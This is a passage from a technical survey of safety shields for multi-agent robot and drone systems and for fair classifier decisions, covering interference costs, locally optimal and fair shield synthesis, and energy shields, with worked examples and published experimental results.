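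With the optimised shares, 15% of runs still had a violation, and the method has not been tested on real robots. One computer also needs data on the whole team to calculate the shares, although each robot then chooses its own action. The linear program maximises the room for manoeuvre and does not account for preferences about which robot should give way. A designer with such preferences could look for the lowest-cost shares among those that every robot can meet.

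Shares can also be all or nothing, with one robot in each pair enforcing the whole constraint. *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (2026) chooses that robot centrally by minimising an upper bound on the total change to the robots' actions. The bound adds a separate term for each constraint, so it can overstate the change when a single manoeuvre avoids two neighbours. In *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025), the robots assign responsibility through a local auction instead. Both methods reduce the number of constraints each robot must handle.

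### Value lost by the change

A small change to an action can do a lot of harm to a task. Steering a delivery robot 10 cm to the left may make it miss a doorway, while stopping a robot that is waiting for its next job costs nothing. Many learning agents already estimate such effects. An agent's Q-value $Q^p(s,a^p)$ is its estimate of the total future reward if it takes action $a^p$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. When a proposal is unsafe, the shield can choose the safe joint action with the highest weighted sum of Q-values:

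$$\bar a \in \arg\max_{\bar a \text{ safe}} \;\sum_p w_p\,Q^p(s,\bar a^p).$$

This is the same as minimising the weighted loss $\sum_p w_p\,[\,Q^p(s,a^p) - Q^p(s,\bar a^p)\,]$, because the proposed actions are fixed.

In the corridor example, suppose the blue robot's Q-values are 10 for entering cell 3, 9 for staying and 7 for backing off, and the orange robot's are 10, 4 and 3 for the same actions. If both robots have equal weight, blue should wait, which gives a total of 19. The total would be 14 if orange waited instead. Unlike the counting cost, the Q-values determine which robot gives way and whether it waits or backs off.

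The loss does not always meet the definition of an interference cost. A learning agent sometimes tries an action that it does not rate highest, and replacing that action can produce a negative loss. A shield that minimised the loss at every step would then override safe proposals. Using the formula only after an unsafe proposal avoids this. The shield also has to read the controllers' Q-values, so it can no longer treat the controllers as black boxes. A human operator has no Q-values.

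Comparing Q-values between agents requires a common scale. Multiplying all of blue's rewards by 10 does not change which policy is best for blue, but blue's Q-values become 100, 90 and 70. The total is now 100 if blue waits and 104 if orange waits, so the shield stops orange. A designer who knows that the scales differ could undo this by giving blue a weight of 0.1. An owner could also inflate an agent's rewards to give it priority.

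Dividing each agent's loss by the gap between its best and worst action would remove differences in scale, but it would also remove real differences in what is at stake. For example, one agent might have Q-values of 10, 9.99 and 9.98 and another 10, 7 and 1, in the same units. If each moved to its second choice, the first agent would lose half its range and the second a third. The shield would therefore override the second agent, which loses 3, to spare the first a loss of 0.01.

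The estimates may also be wrong in the situations where the shield uses them. A controller that proposes an unsafe action may have underestimated the danger, and it may have little experience of the alternatives. Its Q-values also assume that it will keep following its own policy, although the shield may override it again at the next step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) uses a different estimate, for a single agent. It compares the danger of the proposed action with the danger of following a trusted backup policy. If the proposal is worse by more than a threshold, the backup policy takes over. This method uses values to decide when to override, and it doesn't have to rank the replacements.

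*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) tested four ways of choosing a replacement for an unsafe action, using a single controller. The controller drove a car that had to follow another as closely as possible without crashing, and could accelerate, hold its speed or slow down. It learned without a shield for 12,000 episodes, with a penalty for unsafe behaviour, before the researchers added a post-shield. When several safe actions were available, the shield chose at random, aimed for the fewest overrides, aimed for the lowest task cost or took the action with the highest Q-value.

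| Choice of safe action | Task cost | Change | Overrides | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11,371 | – | 13.50 | – |
| Fewest overrides | 11,791 | +3.7% | 11.43 | −15.3% |
| Lowest task cost | 10,768 | −5.3% | 17.43 | +29.1% |
| Controller's Q-values | 11,493 | +1.1% | 14.55 | +7.8% |

Choosing by the controller's own preferences gave a slightly higher cost than choosing at random (11,493 against 11,371). The published table lists this change as −1.1%, but the two costs give +1.1%. If the sign is right and a cost is misprinted, the preferences gave a slightly lower cost than random choice. The paper reports no spread for these figures, so a 1% difference in either direction may be due to chance.

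The rule that aimed for the lowest task cost did better. It also tried to preserve value, but its estimates came from different training. Brorholt and colleagues trained this rule for a further 4,000 episodes with the shield in place, whereas the controller had learned its Q-values without a shield. The controller's preferences may also have kept the car close to the one ahead, which would explain why the shield had to intervene more often. This suggests that a shield should rank replacements by values learned in the shielded system, though the evidence comes from one task with one car.

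For this car, all four rules for picking replacement actions after learning did much worse than a pre-shield, which let the controller learn with only safe actions to choose from. The pre-shielded controller had a task cost of 6,912, 39.2% below that of the random choice. The test had only one controller, so it did not cover the weighted sum over agents or the problem of scale, which arise only when the shield has to decide which agent gives way.

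## Minimising cost over a run of overrides

An override changes the state in which the controllers make their next proposals, so the replacement with the lowest cost now can lead to more overrides later. Suppose two warehouse drones, A and B, wait at the entrance to a one-way aisle that only one drone may occupy at a time. A carries a heavy load and needs four steps to fly through, while B needs one. Overriding A costs 3 per step and overriding B costs 1. Both drones propose to enter.

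A shield that minimises the cost of each step separately stops B, because stopping B costs 1 and stopping A costs 3. A then occupies the aisle for four steps. If B's controller proposes to enter at each step, the shield has to stop B four times, for a total cost of 4. Stopping A instead would have cost 3 in total, because B would have flown through during that step and A would have followed at the next without another override.

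### Deviation periods and local optimality

Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore add up costs over what they call a deviation period, an unbroken run of steps in which the shield's output differs from the proposed joint action. If a period starts at step $i$ and the shield next passes on a proposal unchanged at step $j$, the accumulated cost is

$$C = \sum_{t=i}^{j-1} c(a_t,\bar a_t).$$

The shield cannot know what the controllers will propose next, so the paper compares shields by their worst case. For a shield $S$ and a history $h$ of observations, proposals and outputs, let $V_S(h)$ be the highest accumulated cost of any deviation period that could follow, whatever the environment and the controllers do. The shield $S$ is *locally optimal* if

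$$V_S(h) \le V_{S'}(h) \quad\text{for every history } h \text{ and every other shield } S'.$$

In the aisle, the worst case is 4 if the shield stops B and 3 if it stops A, so a locally optimal shield stops A.

Such a shield looks ahead, but it cannot act early because the ban on unnecessary interference forbids it to change a safe proposal. Suppose that slowing A slightly two steps before the entrance would cost 1 and let B through first. The shield still has to wait until both drones propose to enter. Bloem and colleagues similarly prove that a shield that is optimal under their own definition cannot deviate from the controller's output while the controller could still avoid a violation.

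### Why consecutive errors need a bound

A faulty controller might make a wrong proposal at every step for ever. Every shield would then have to override it each time, and since each override costs at least 1, every shield would have an infinite worst-case cost and none would be better than another under the definition.

Limiting the length of the shield's overrides does not solve this. Pandya and Wakankar (2019), in *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields*, tried to compute a single-system shield that would never override the system for more than a fixed number of steps in a row. Their tool reported that no such shield exists, because a system that keeps making errors forces the shield to keep correcting them.

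Bharadwaj and colleagues instead assume that the controllers never make more than $b$ wrong joint proposals in a row, and they compare shields only on runs that satisfy this assumption. They argue that developers often build agents separately, each for its own task, so errors appear when the agents meet. If the agents meet rarely and briefly, runs of errors are also rare and short.

Whether a proposal is wrong depends partly on what the shield did before. B's proposal to enter the aisle is wrong only while A is inside, so the same controllers can produce four wrong proposals in a row under one shield and a single one under another. The value of $b$ therefore affects which drone the shield stops:

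| Bound $b$ | Worst-case cost of stopping B | Worst-case cost of stopping A | Drone stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | B |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | B |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Either |
| 4 or more | 4 | 3 | A |

With $b=1$, the shield minimises the cost of each step separately. With $b=2$, it stops B on the assumption that B's controller will try to enter at most twice in a row. If the controller tries four times, the shield incurs a cost of 4 where 3 would have been enough. To avoid this, the designer needs to set $b$ to at least the length of the longest conflict a replacement could cause, which here is the time A spends in the aisle.

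### Computing the shield

The computation starts from the winning region $W$ of the safety rule, the set of states from which safety can still be guaranteed. Bharadwaj and colleagues build a new safety game in which the opponent chooses both the observation $l$ and the joint proposal $a$, because the shield must cope with any controllers. The shield answers with its output $\bar a$. Each state of this game consists of a state $g$ of the original game and two true-or-false flags:

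- $u$ is true if the last proposal was wrong, meaning that $\delta(g,l,a)$ lies outside $W$;
- $t$ is true if the shield deviated, meaning that $\bar a \neq a$.

The original state moves to $\delta(g,l,\bar a)$, since the environment responds to the shield's output. A state of the new game is safe if $g$ is in $W$ and $t$ is true only when $u$ is true. The condition on $g$ ensures correctness, and the condition on the flags rules out unnecessary interference.

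Solving this game yields its most permissive winning strategy, which lists every output that a shield meeting both requirements may choose in each situation. The list contains only the original proposal if that proposal is safe, and if it is wrong, every replacement that keeps the system in $W$, such as the eight in the corridor example.

The next stage adds a counter $v$ for consecutive wrong proposals. It starts at 0, increases by 1 after each wrong proposal and returns to 0 after a correct one. Once it reaches $b+1$, the assumption has failed and the counter stays there for good. The shield wins a play if the counter reaches $b+1$ or if the play contains infinitely many steps without an override, so deviation periods must keep ending unless the controllers break the assumption. This is a generalised reactivity(1), or GR(1), condition, a class for which practical synthesis algorithms exist.

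In this game, the requirement that deviation periods end adds nothing, because a safe proposal forces the shield to stop deviating. Each period therefore lasts exactly as long as the controllers' run of errors. The requirement would matter for a shield that may keep deviating after the controllers have recovered, such as the *k*-stabilizing shields that Pandya and Wakankar describe, which allow up to $k$ further steps.

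If the assumption fails, the shield still chooses from the permissive strategy's lists, so the system remains safe within the model, but the cost guarantee no longer holds. Once the counter reaches $b+1$, it stays there, so a single long run of errors removes the guarantee permanently, even if the controllers behave well afterwards. A designer might prefer to reset the counter at the next correct proposal, but the published construction does not.

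The last stage assigns the interference cost $c(a,\bar a)$ to each move and selects the outputs that minimise the worst-case total until the deviation period ends. The paper takes this method from *Shortcut through an evil door* (Jing, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit, 2013), which developed it for robots that must reach goals in an adversarial environment. The method measures a path to a goal by the number of phases in which the robot waits for the environment and by the cost of the robot's own actions. For a shield, the goal is a step without an override, and the interference cost replaces the action cost.

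Because a deviation period lasts at most $b$ steps under the assumption, a short recursion shows what the optimisation has to find. Let $V_k(g)$ be the lowest worst-case cost still to come in state $g$ after $k$ consecutive wrong proposals. Then $V_b(g)=0$, because the assumption rules out another error, and for $k<b$

$$V_k(g) = \max_{(l,a)\text{ wrong in }g}\;\; \min_{\bar a\text{ safe}} \;\bigl[\,c(a,\bar a) + V_{k+1}(\delta(g,l,\bar a))\,\bigr].$$

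If no proposal can be wrong in $g$, then $V_k(g)=0$. The maximum represents the worst proposal the controllers could make, and the minimum represents the shield's best response to it.

For the aisle with $b=4$, stopping A costs 3 and makes further conflict impossible, so the total is $3+0=3$. Stopping B costs 1, but B can then make three more wrong proposals at a cost of 1 each, so the total is $1+3=4$. With $b=2$, B can make only one more wrong proposal after being stopped, so the total for stopping B falls to $1+1=2$.

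### The grid and the warehouse

Bharadwaj and colleagues used the synthesis tool Slugs to compute shields for two systems, on a laptop processor with 8 GB of memory. One was the grid with the shared charging station. Its rules prohibited collisions, simultaneous charging, and entering the station right after the other agent had left.

The other was the warehouse with three drones, which had 12 pick-up points in each row of shelves, a drop-off location and a charging station. The drones had to keep a minimum distance apart, and only one could enter a row of shelves at a time. Only one drone could use the charging station or the drop-off point at once, and none was allowed to run out of power elsewhere. Because each action was a whole trajectory, a single override replaced an entire flight segment.

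| System | $b$ | Game states | Time for permissive strategy | Time for cost optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, two agents | 2 | 887 | 245 s | 67 s |
| Grid, two agents | 5 | 3,456 | 245 s | 830 s |
| Warehouse, three drones | 2 | 41,544 | 3,545 s | 3,019 s |
| Warehouse, three drones | 5 | about 750,000 | 3,545 s | 9,822 s |

Computing the permissive strategy takes the same time for both bounds because the counter is added afterwards. The strategy also does not depend on the interference costs, so a designer who changes the agent weights has to repeat only the cost optimisation. For the warehouse with $b=5$, the optimisation takes about 2 hours 44 minutes of the total 3 hours 43 minutes, all of it before the drones fly.

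Raising $b$ from 2 to 5 increases the number of counter values from four to seven. The number of states grew by a factor of 3.9 for the grid and about 18 for the warehouse, compared with the 1.75 that would result if states were spread evenly over the counter values. The paper attributes the growth to the counter but does not explain why it is so large. The time for cost optimisation grew by a factor of 12 for the grid and 3.3 for the warehouse. Slugs handles whole sets of states in compressed form, which may be why the time did not grow in proportion to the number of states.

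The paper does not list the agent weights for either system, the costs the shields incurred or the number of overrides. It also does not compare the locally optimal shields with shields that minimise each step separately. The experiments therefore show that the computation is feasible for two or three agents, but not how much cost the look-ahead saves.

The paper does not state which bound $b$ it used for the charging-station run, in which the shield held back agent 2 and then overrode both agents. With $b=2$, the second override would have been the last one the assumption allowed, so there would have been no later cost to reduce. Holding back agent 2 alone looks like a safe and lower-cost choice at that step.

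### Errors after the period ends

A locally optimal shield does not account for anything after the current deviation period. Suppose A needs ten steps to fly through the aisle, and B's controller proposes to enter at every other step and to wait in between. The controllers never make two wrong proposals in a row, so a bound of $b=1$ is correct. With this bound, the shield stops B at a cost of 1, and the period ends when B proposes to wait. But B tries again two steps later, and by the time A leaves the aisle, the shield has stopped B five times. The total cost is 5, whereas stopping A once would have cost 3.

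The total cost is higher than necessary, even though the shield is locally optimal and the assumption holds. A larger $b$ happens to fix this example, because the shield then prepares for B to try at every step. But the shield is then planning for a longer run of errors than the controllers ever make, and the calculation still gives no weight to errors in later periods.

Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore recommend this objective for systems in which wrong outputs are rare. If a fleet of drones has one conflict a day, the state the shield leaves them in probably has little effect on the next conflict. In a crowded warehouse, where conflicts follow one another within seconds, a replacement that ends the current period at low cost may lead to the next one. Minimising the long-run average cost accounts for this by including every later period.

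### Expected and discounted costs

The worst case can also differ greatly from what usually happens. In the original aisle example, suppose B's controller repeats its proposal at each of the three remaining steps with probability $q$. Stopping B then has an expected cost of $1+3q$, which exceeds 3 only if $q$ is greater than two thirds. If B's controller usually drops the proposal or finds another route, stopping B has the lower expected cost, although a locally optimal shield with $b=4$ would stop A.

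Pandya and Wakankar minimise expected cost in this way for a single system with several on-off outputs. Their cost is the number of outputs the shield changes, which corresponds to the counting cost if each agent controls one output. The shield minimises the expected total over the current step and the next $H$ steps, treating all input sequences as equally likely. With $H=0$, it minimises the cost of each step separately.

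They tested this on a rule that required one output to stay on after each request until another came on, within five steps. With random inputs, the shield overrode the system's output at 16.7% of steps for $H=0$ and 14.3% for $H=10$, so looking ahead reduced overrides by about a seventh. It also produced a smaller shield, with 8 states instead of 13. A shield that met the rule without minimising deviations overrode the output at 75% of steps, so most of the improvement came from minimising deviations at all, rather than from looking ahead.

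These figures come from one small rule, and the system tested was a random signal generator that made errors far more often than a trained controller would. The test also didn't include agents with different weights, and look-ahead may matter more when weights differ. In the aisle example, both choices override one drone at the first step, and stopping B has the lower cost at that step only because of the weights.

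Pandya and Wakankar also combined the minimisation with several hard limits on deviation, such as a limit on how long the shield may keep deviating after the system recovers. For a given $H$, all the versions that could be built were identical, so the limits had no additional effect in this test. The limits still provide a guarantee that an expected cost does not, and Pandya and Wakankar recommend using both.

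Another option is to discount later costs. Meyer, Rungger and colleagues (2017), in *Quantitative Implementation Strategies for Safety Controllers*, choose among safe actions by minimising the worst-case value of

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\lambda^i c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the cost at step $i$ and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\lambda=0$, only the current step counts. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, later steps count almost as much as the current one, and the limit is the long-run average.

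Their method selects actions directly instead of correcting another controller's proposals, so the costs measure task performance rather than interference. The researchers simulated a building's heating and ventilation system and a cart that balances a pole. One cost for the cart was the squared distance from the upright, central position. Its long-run average was 1.610 with $\lambda=0$, 0.023 with $\lambda=15/16$ and 1.246 with $\lambda=1$. Planning for the best worst-case average ($\lambda=1$) gave an actual average about 54 times as high as planning with a discount of $\lambda=15/16$. Across both systems and several cost functions, $\lambda=1$ was almost never the best choice in simulation, and the best value differed from case to case.

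Meyer and colleagues attribute this to the coarse model. To guarantee safety, the model includes some transitions that the real system cannot make. Over a long horizon, the imagined opponent can combine these into sequences that never occur, which makes the controller too cautious. They tried to reproduce the worst case in the heating system by choosing the disturbances themselves, but mostly could not.

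A multi-agent shield has a similar problem, because its model allows the controllers to make any proposal at any time. A very large $b$ could lead it to override an important drone now to avoid a run of errors that its controllers would never make. This is a reason to base $b$ on logged conflicts where possible, although a log may not include the longest conflict.

### Later work with several agents

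The size of the game limits where this method can be used, since experiments with three drones already took hours. Later work on groups of agents has tended to avoid a single central optimisation. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, for example, computes a separate shield for each road junction and minimises interference together with a measure of traffic performance.

*Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) computes corrections while the agents are moving. Each agent has an enforcer that checks its planned path a fixed number of steps $\ell$ ahead. If there is a conflict ahead, the agent with the highest priority in the group keeps its path and the others find new ones. The paper proves that, in a group of $n$ agents, an enforcer makes its agent deviate for at most $n^2\ell$ steps before the agent reaches its destination. For three drones that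 look five steps ahead, the limit is 45 steps.

This bound limits the length of a detour but not its cost, and an enforcer uses a priority order instead of searching for the lowest-cost correction. In exchange, it does not have to build the joint game in advance, and it can change an agent's path in time proportional to $n^2$ if the look-ahead and the maximum length of a deviation are fixed.

*Quantitative Strategy Templates* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness of optimal strategies, which is that they usually keep only one action for each situation. If that action becomes unavailable at run time, for example because a person blocks a doorway, the strategy must be recomputed. The paper studies two-player games in which each move adds to or draws on a store of energy that must never fall below zero. It labels each move with the smallest store at which the player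 can take it and still be certain of winning. At run time, the player can choose any move that the current store allows.

The paper does not apply this to shields or to groups of agents. A shield could treat interference cost as energy drawn from a store that recovers at steps without an override. It could choose among several replacements while the store is high, but would have to use lower-cost ones as the store runs low. The shield would still need an assumption about the controllers, because errors at every step would exhaust any store.

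## Sharing overrides fairly among agents

Fixed agent weights favour the same agents every time. With weights of 2 for the blue robot and 1 for the orange one, orange gives way at all 100 of 100 meetings in the corridor. Equal weights may not help, because a shield that breaks ties by a fixed rule also picks the same robot each time. This matters when each agent has its own task, because a delivery drone that always has to wait may never deliver anything, even though the fleet stays safe.

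### The 2019 definition

Bharadwaj and colleagues address this by defining a fair shield, which must not override the same agent for ever if it could choose another. The definition uses minimal correcting sets, the sets of agents that can restore safety together when no smaller part of the set can. For an agent $p$, let $\mathrm{Alt}_p$ be the set of steps at which the joint proposal is wrong and at least one minimal correcting set contains $p$ while another does not. These are the steps at which the shield could spare $p$. A shield is fair if the following holds for every agent $p$ and every possible run:

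$$\mathrm{Alt}_p \text{ is infinite} \;\Rightarrow\; \bar a_t^p = a_t^p \text{ for infinitely many } t \in \mathrm{Alt}_p.$$

In the corridor, every meeting over cell 3 is in $\mathrm{Alt}_p$ for both robots. If the robots keep meeting, a shield that alternates which one it stops is fair, while a shield that always stops orange or always stops both is unfair. Conflicts that only orange can resolve don't count, because the shield has no choice.

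### Flags and the Streett condition

To compute a fair shield, Bharadwaj and colleagues start from the same list of safe replacements as for a cost-optimal shield. They then add two true-or-false flags for each agent to the states of the game:

- $m_p$ is true if the latest step was in $\mathrm{Alt}_p$;
- $c_p$ is true if the shield overrode $p$ at that step.

With $n$ agents, the flags can multiply the number of states by up to $4^n$, which is 64 for three drones and about a million for ten. The shield wins a play if

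$$\bigwedge_{p}\Bigl(m_p \text{ infinitely often} \;\Rightarrow\; (m_p \text{ and not } c_p) \text{ infinitely often}\Bigr).$$

This is a Streett condition, a list of requirements of the form "if one thing recurs forever, so must another". Standard algorithms solve games with such conditions. The GR(1) condition used for cost-optimal shields would be too weak here, because it requires nothing unless all the "if" parts hold. If a single drone stopped having conflicts, the condition would be met however the shield treated the others.

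A simple rotation also satisfies the definition. The shield keeps the agents in a queue. At each conflict, it finds the first agent in the queue that it could spare, overrides a minimal correcting set that excludes that agent, and moves the agent to the back. Every such choice keeps the system in the winning region, so the shield always has a safe replacement. At most $n-1$ agents can be ahead of any agent, so the shield spares each agent at least once in every $n$ conflicts where it could spare that agent. The 2019 definition does not require such a bound.

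### What the definition allows

A shield that stops blue instead of orange only at meetings 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would still be fair, although the share of meetings at which it spares orange falls towards zero. No finite record can prove a shield unfair. Even if one drone gave way at all of the last million conflicts, the shield might start sparing it later.

A shield that minimises long-run average cost could also satisfy this definition of fairness while still stopping orange almost every time. After a million meetings, the shield that spares orange at powers of ten has spared it seven times. Its total cost is 1,000,007, compared with 1,000,000 for always stopping orange.

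Fairness can conflict with local optimality, which minimises the worst-case cost of each unbroken run of overrides. If the controllers never make two wrong proposals in a row, always stopping orange limits the cost of each run to 1. A fair shield sometimes has to stop blue at a cost of 2, so no shield for the corridor is both fair and locally optimal with these weights. With equal weights, a shield that alternates between stopping orange and stopping blue is both. Bharadwaj and colleagues give separate procedures for fair and cost-optimal shields but do not combine them. Their experiments cover only cost-optimal shields.

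Like the counting cost, the definition does not depend on which agent caused a conflict. If orange proposes to enter the cell where blue is staying, the shield could move blue instead of stopping orange, so the step is in $\mathrm{Alt}_p$ for orange. If orange keeps trying and has no other conflicts, a fair shield must push blue aside infinitely often, so a controller can gain by proposing collisions.

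It also counts all of an agent's conflicts together. In the warehouse, a drone could give way to the high-cost orange drone every time and still count as fairly treated, as long as the shield sometimes did not override it in conflicts with the third drone.

### Rising costs, budgets and the largest total

A designer who wants a fairer split can make the cost of an override depend on earlier ones. One option is to charge

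$$w_p\,(1+r_p)$$

for overriding agent $p$, where $r_p$ is the number of times the shield overrode $p$ in the last five conflicts. Other options are to cap the number of overrides for each agent, or to make the largest total borne by any agent as small as possible. The table applies these rules to 12 meetings in the corridor, with a weight of 2 for blue and 1 for orange. Total costs use the original weights, and ties go against orange.

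| Rule | Orange stopped | Blue stopped | Total cost | Larger robot total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| At most 9 stops for orange | 9 | 3 | 15 | 9 |
| Rising costs | 8 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| Minimise the larger total cost | 8 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| Minimise the larger number of stops | 6 | 6 | 18 | 12 |

Rising costs make the shield stop orange twice, then blue once, and repeat. After six meetings, the last five include three stops for orange and two for blue. Stopping orange again would cost $1\times(1+3)=4$ and stopping blue $2\times(1+2)=6$, so the shield stops orange. The weights now set the ratio of overrides instead of deciding every conflict the same way. Stopping both robots equally often puts a total cost of 12 on blue, as much as fixed weights put on orange, even though it looks fairest. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the weights measure real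 harm to each robot's task or only the designer's preference.

A finite record can reveal a breach of a budget, so a designer can add budgets to the safety rule. But a strict budget can make the rule impossible to satisfy. If orange has used all nine of its stops and only orange can resolve the next conflict, the shield must break either the budget or the collision rule. Counting only avoidable overrides solves this problem, though the budgets together must still cover all possible conflicts. The counters also enlarge the game. A budget of nine for each of three drones multiplies the number of states by up to 1,000, not counting the clock that resets the budgets. For the smaller warehouse game, that would mean more than 41 million states.

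Minimising the largest total can leave the other agents unprotected. If one drone has a total of 20 from conflicts that only it could resolve, the shield can let a second drone's total reach 20 while a third's stays at zero, without raising the maximum. Breaking ties by the second-largest total, then the third-largest, avoids this. Totals that never expire also penalise new drones, which start at zero and have to give way until they catch up. Rising costs that depend only on recent conflicts avoid this problem but don't account for older overrides.

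### Waiting times in urban air traffic

Air-taxi traffic raises a similar question, because giving one aircraft a landing slot can make another wait. The review *Urban Air Mobility* (2025) describes a later design by Bharadwaj and other co-authors in which "vertihubs" manage local airspace and "vertiports" oversee the vehicles. Each component follows a contract that lets it operate independently while keeping the whole network safe. The design is also meant to handle heavy traffic.

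*Near-Optimal Reactive Synthesis Incorporating Runtime Information* (2020) includes a controller for a hub with three vertiports. The hub limits how many aircraft may land at once and makes the others wait. It must eventually grant every landing request, as long as the number of open requests stays below a limit. Like the definition of a fair shield, this requirement sets no deadline, so the paper adds a cost function and also aims to bound delays. The controller is not a fair shield, but it shows how a cost function can make a guarantee without a deadline more useful in practice.

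### Fairness shields for decisions about people

The fairness shields in Cano Córdoba's thesis balance a classifier's decisions between groups of people, not overrides between agents. In *Fairness Shields*, Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) explain how to compute a shield that keeps the difference between groups below a limit at the least expected cost.

People arrive one at a time. For each person, the shield receives their group $g$, the classifier's recommendation $r$ and the cost $c$ of reversing it. After $T$ people, the bias must not exceed a threshold $\varepsilon$. Under demographic parity, for example, the bias is the difference between the two groups' acceptance rates. The shield also needs $\theta(x)$, the probability that the next input is $x=(g,r,c)$.

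The computation works backwards from the end. Let $v(\tau)$ be the lowest expected cost still to come after a record $\tau$ of inputs and decisions. After $T$ people, $v(\tau)$ is 0 if the bias is within the threshold and infinite otherwise. Before then,

$$v(\tau)=\sum_{x=(g,r,c)}\theta(x)\,\min\bigl\{\,v(\tau,(x,r)),\;\; c+v(\tau,(x,1-r))\,\bigr\}.$$

The first term in the minimum is the cost of following the recommendation, and the second is the cost of reversing it.

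Suppose $T=2$ and the classifier recommends accepting the first applicant, who is from group a. Reversing that recommendation costs 1, and reversing one for someone from group b costs 5. The second applicant is equally likely to come from either group, and the classifier accepts 20% of applicants from group b. If one person comes from each group, the shield must accept both or neither. Accepting the first applicant has an expected later cost of $0.5\times0.8\times5=2$. Rejecting the first costs 1 now and an expected $0.5\times0.2\times5=0.5$ later, for a total of 1.5, so the shield rejects an applicant the classifier would have accepted. Bharadwaj and colleagues' ban on unnecessary interference would rule out this early correction.

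Computing $v$ for every possible record takes time that grows exponentially with $T$. Cano and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that the final bias depends only on a few counters. Demographic parity needs four counters, which track the number of applicants and the number accepted in each group. With $p$ counters, the running time is at most proportional to $T^p$ times the number of possible inputs. At $T=100$, the four counters can take about 4.6 million combinations of values, and computing the shield took about a second.

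Experiments with these shields used four standard datasets, including income and credit data, and a constant cost per reversal. Classifiers broke the demographic parity limit in 44% of cases without a shield and in none with one. An inaccurate $\theta$ can raise the cost, but the shield still guarantees that the limit is met.

Reusing the same shield in every period doesn't ensure fairness across all periods. In a version of Cano and colleagues' counterexample with periods of 50 people, one person from group a and 49 from group b apply in the first period, and the shield rejects them all. In the second period, 49 from group a and one from group b apply, and it accepts them all. Each period has zero bias, but overall the shield has accepted 49 of 50 people from group a and one of 50 from group b. Cano and colleagues also propose recomputing the shield at the start of each period to account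 for earlier periods. Comparing agents' override *rates* shift by shift would have the same flaw, but capping the *number* of overrides per shift would not, because the caps add up across shifts.

The same recursion could divide overrides between agents, using counters to track how often each agent gave way. The main difficulty is that the published method assumes decisions don't affect who arrives next. Stopping a drone changes where the next conflict occurs, so the recursion would have to include the drones' positions as well as the counters.

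### Energy shields

The fairness shields of 2024 guarantee a limit at fixed times but not where the acceptance rates settle in the long run. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) replaces the all-or-nothing correction with a random one that becomes more likely as past decisions become more unbalanced. The paper's basic example is a website that shows each visitor an advertisement from company A or B. Without a shield, the website picks A with probability $p$. Let $\mu$ be A's share of the advertisements so far.

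An energy function $\zeta(\mu)$, with values between 0 and 1, is zero at a chosen pivot $\mu_0$ and does not fall as $\mu$ moves away from it. If A's share is at or below the pivot, the shield changes a B into an A with probability $\zeta(\mu)$. Above the pivot, it changes an A into a B with the same probability. A's chance of getting the next advertisement is therefore

$$f(\mu)=\begin{cases}p+(1-p)\,\zeta(\mu) & \text{if } \mu\le\mu_0,\\ p\,(1-\zeta(\mu)) & \text{if } \mu>\mu_0.\end{cases}$$

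Cano and colleagues prove that A's share converges to the one point $\mu^*$ where $f(\mu^*)=\mu^*$. In the long run, the shield changes a fraction $|\mu^*-p|$ of the decisions. For example, if $p=0.3$ and the target is 0.5, $\zeta(0.5)$ must be $0.2/0.7$, or about 0.29, and the shield changes 20% of decisions. The pivot has to be above 0.5, because the shield stops correcting at the pivot while the website's decisions keep moving the share back towards 0.3.

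Energy shields also limit how often the share leaves a wider interval along the way, but only with high probability. For a target of 0.5 and an interval from 0.4 to 0.6, with $p$ and the pivot inside it, the proven upper bound on the chance of being outside after $t$ decisions is $2e^{-t/3200}$. This bound is loose and exceeds 1 for about the first 2,200 decisions, so the method calculates the probabilities for those steps directly.

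The tests used three standard datasets, with 500 people in each run. The table gives averages over 18 combinations of dataset, protected attribute and training method.

| Shield | Final difference in acceptance rates | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.026 | 24.7 |
| Same fairness shield each period | 0.036 | 23.5 |
| Fairness shield recomputed each period | 0.072 | 5.9 |

The energy shields had a long-run limit of 0.075, stricter than the 0.15 limit for the others. The energy shields achieved more balance but made about four times as many changes as the recomputed shield, which met its own limit on average.

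For agents, the same idea would work much like rising costs. In the corridor, let $\mu$ be the share of meetings at which orange gives way. Fixed weights correspond to $p=1$. With $\zeta(2/3)=1/3$ and a pivot below two thirds, orange's share would converge to two thirds, the same split as in the table of 12 meetings. The 2019 definition is much weaker, since it allows the share to approach 100%. Both replacements are safe, so the random choice cannot cause a collision within the model. But the calculation assumes that either robot can give way at every meeting. If only one robot can give way at some meetings, the shield would have to adjust the probabilities at the others to reach the same share.

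## Weighing overrides against performance

The shields of Bharadwaj and colleagues may change a joint action only if it is unsafe. But a controller can perform badly without breaking a safety rule. A traffic-light controller that never shows green to two crossing roads at the same time is safe, even if it leaves one road at red while the queue grows. A designer who wants the shield to step in here has to let it change safe actions too. Interference cost alone can't guide these overrides, because the shield could keep it at zero by never overriding anything. The shield also needs a performance cost, which measures how badly the whole system does its task and applies even when the shield leaves the controller alone.

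### Two scores and a trade-off weight

*Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* builds on a 2019 formulation by Avni and colleagues, in which the plant (the system under control) moves to a new state partly at random after each action. At a road junction, for example, nobody knows exactly when the next cars will arrive.

Avni and colleagues define both costs with weighted automata, which attach a number to each transition. The value of a weighted automaton for an infinite sequence is the long-run average of these numbers. One automaton reads the plant's states and the actions it receives, and its value is the performance cost $P$. The other reads the proposed actions and the shield's outputs, and its value is the interference cost $I$. The best shield minimises

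$$\max_{\text{controllers}}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\lambda\, I + (1-\lambda)\, P\bigr],$$

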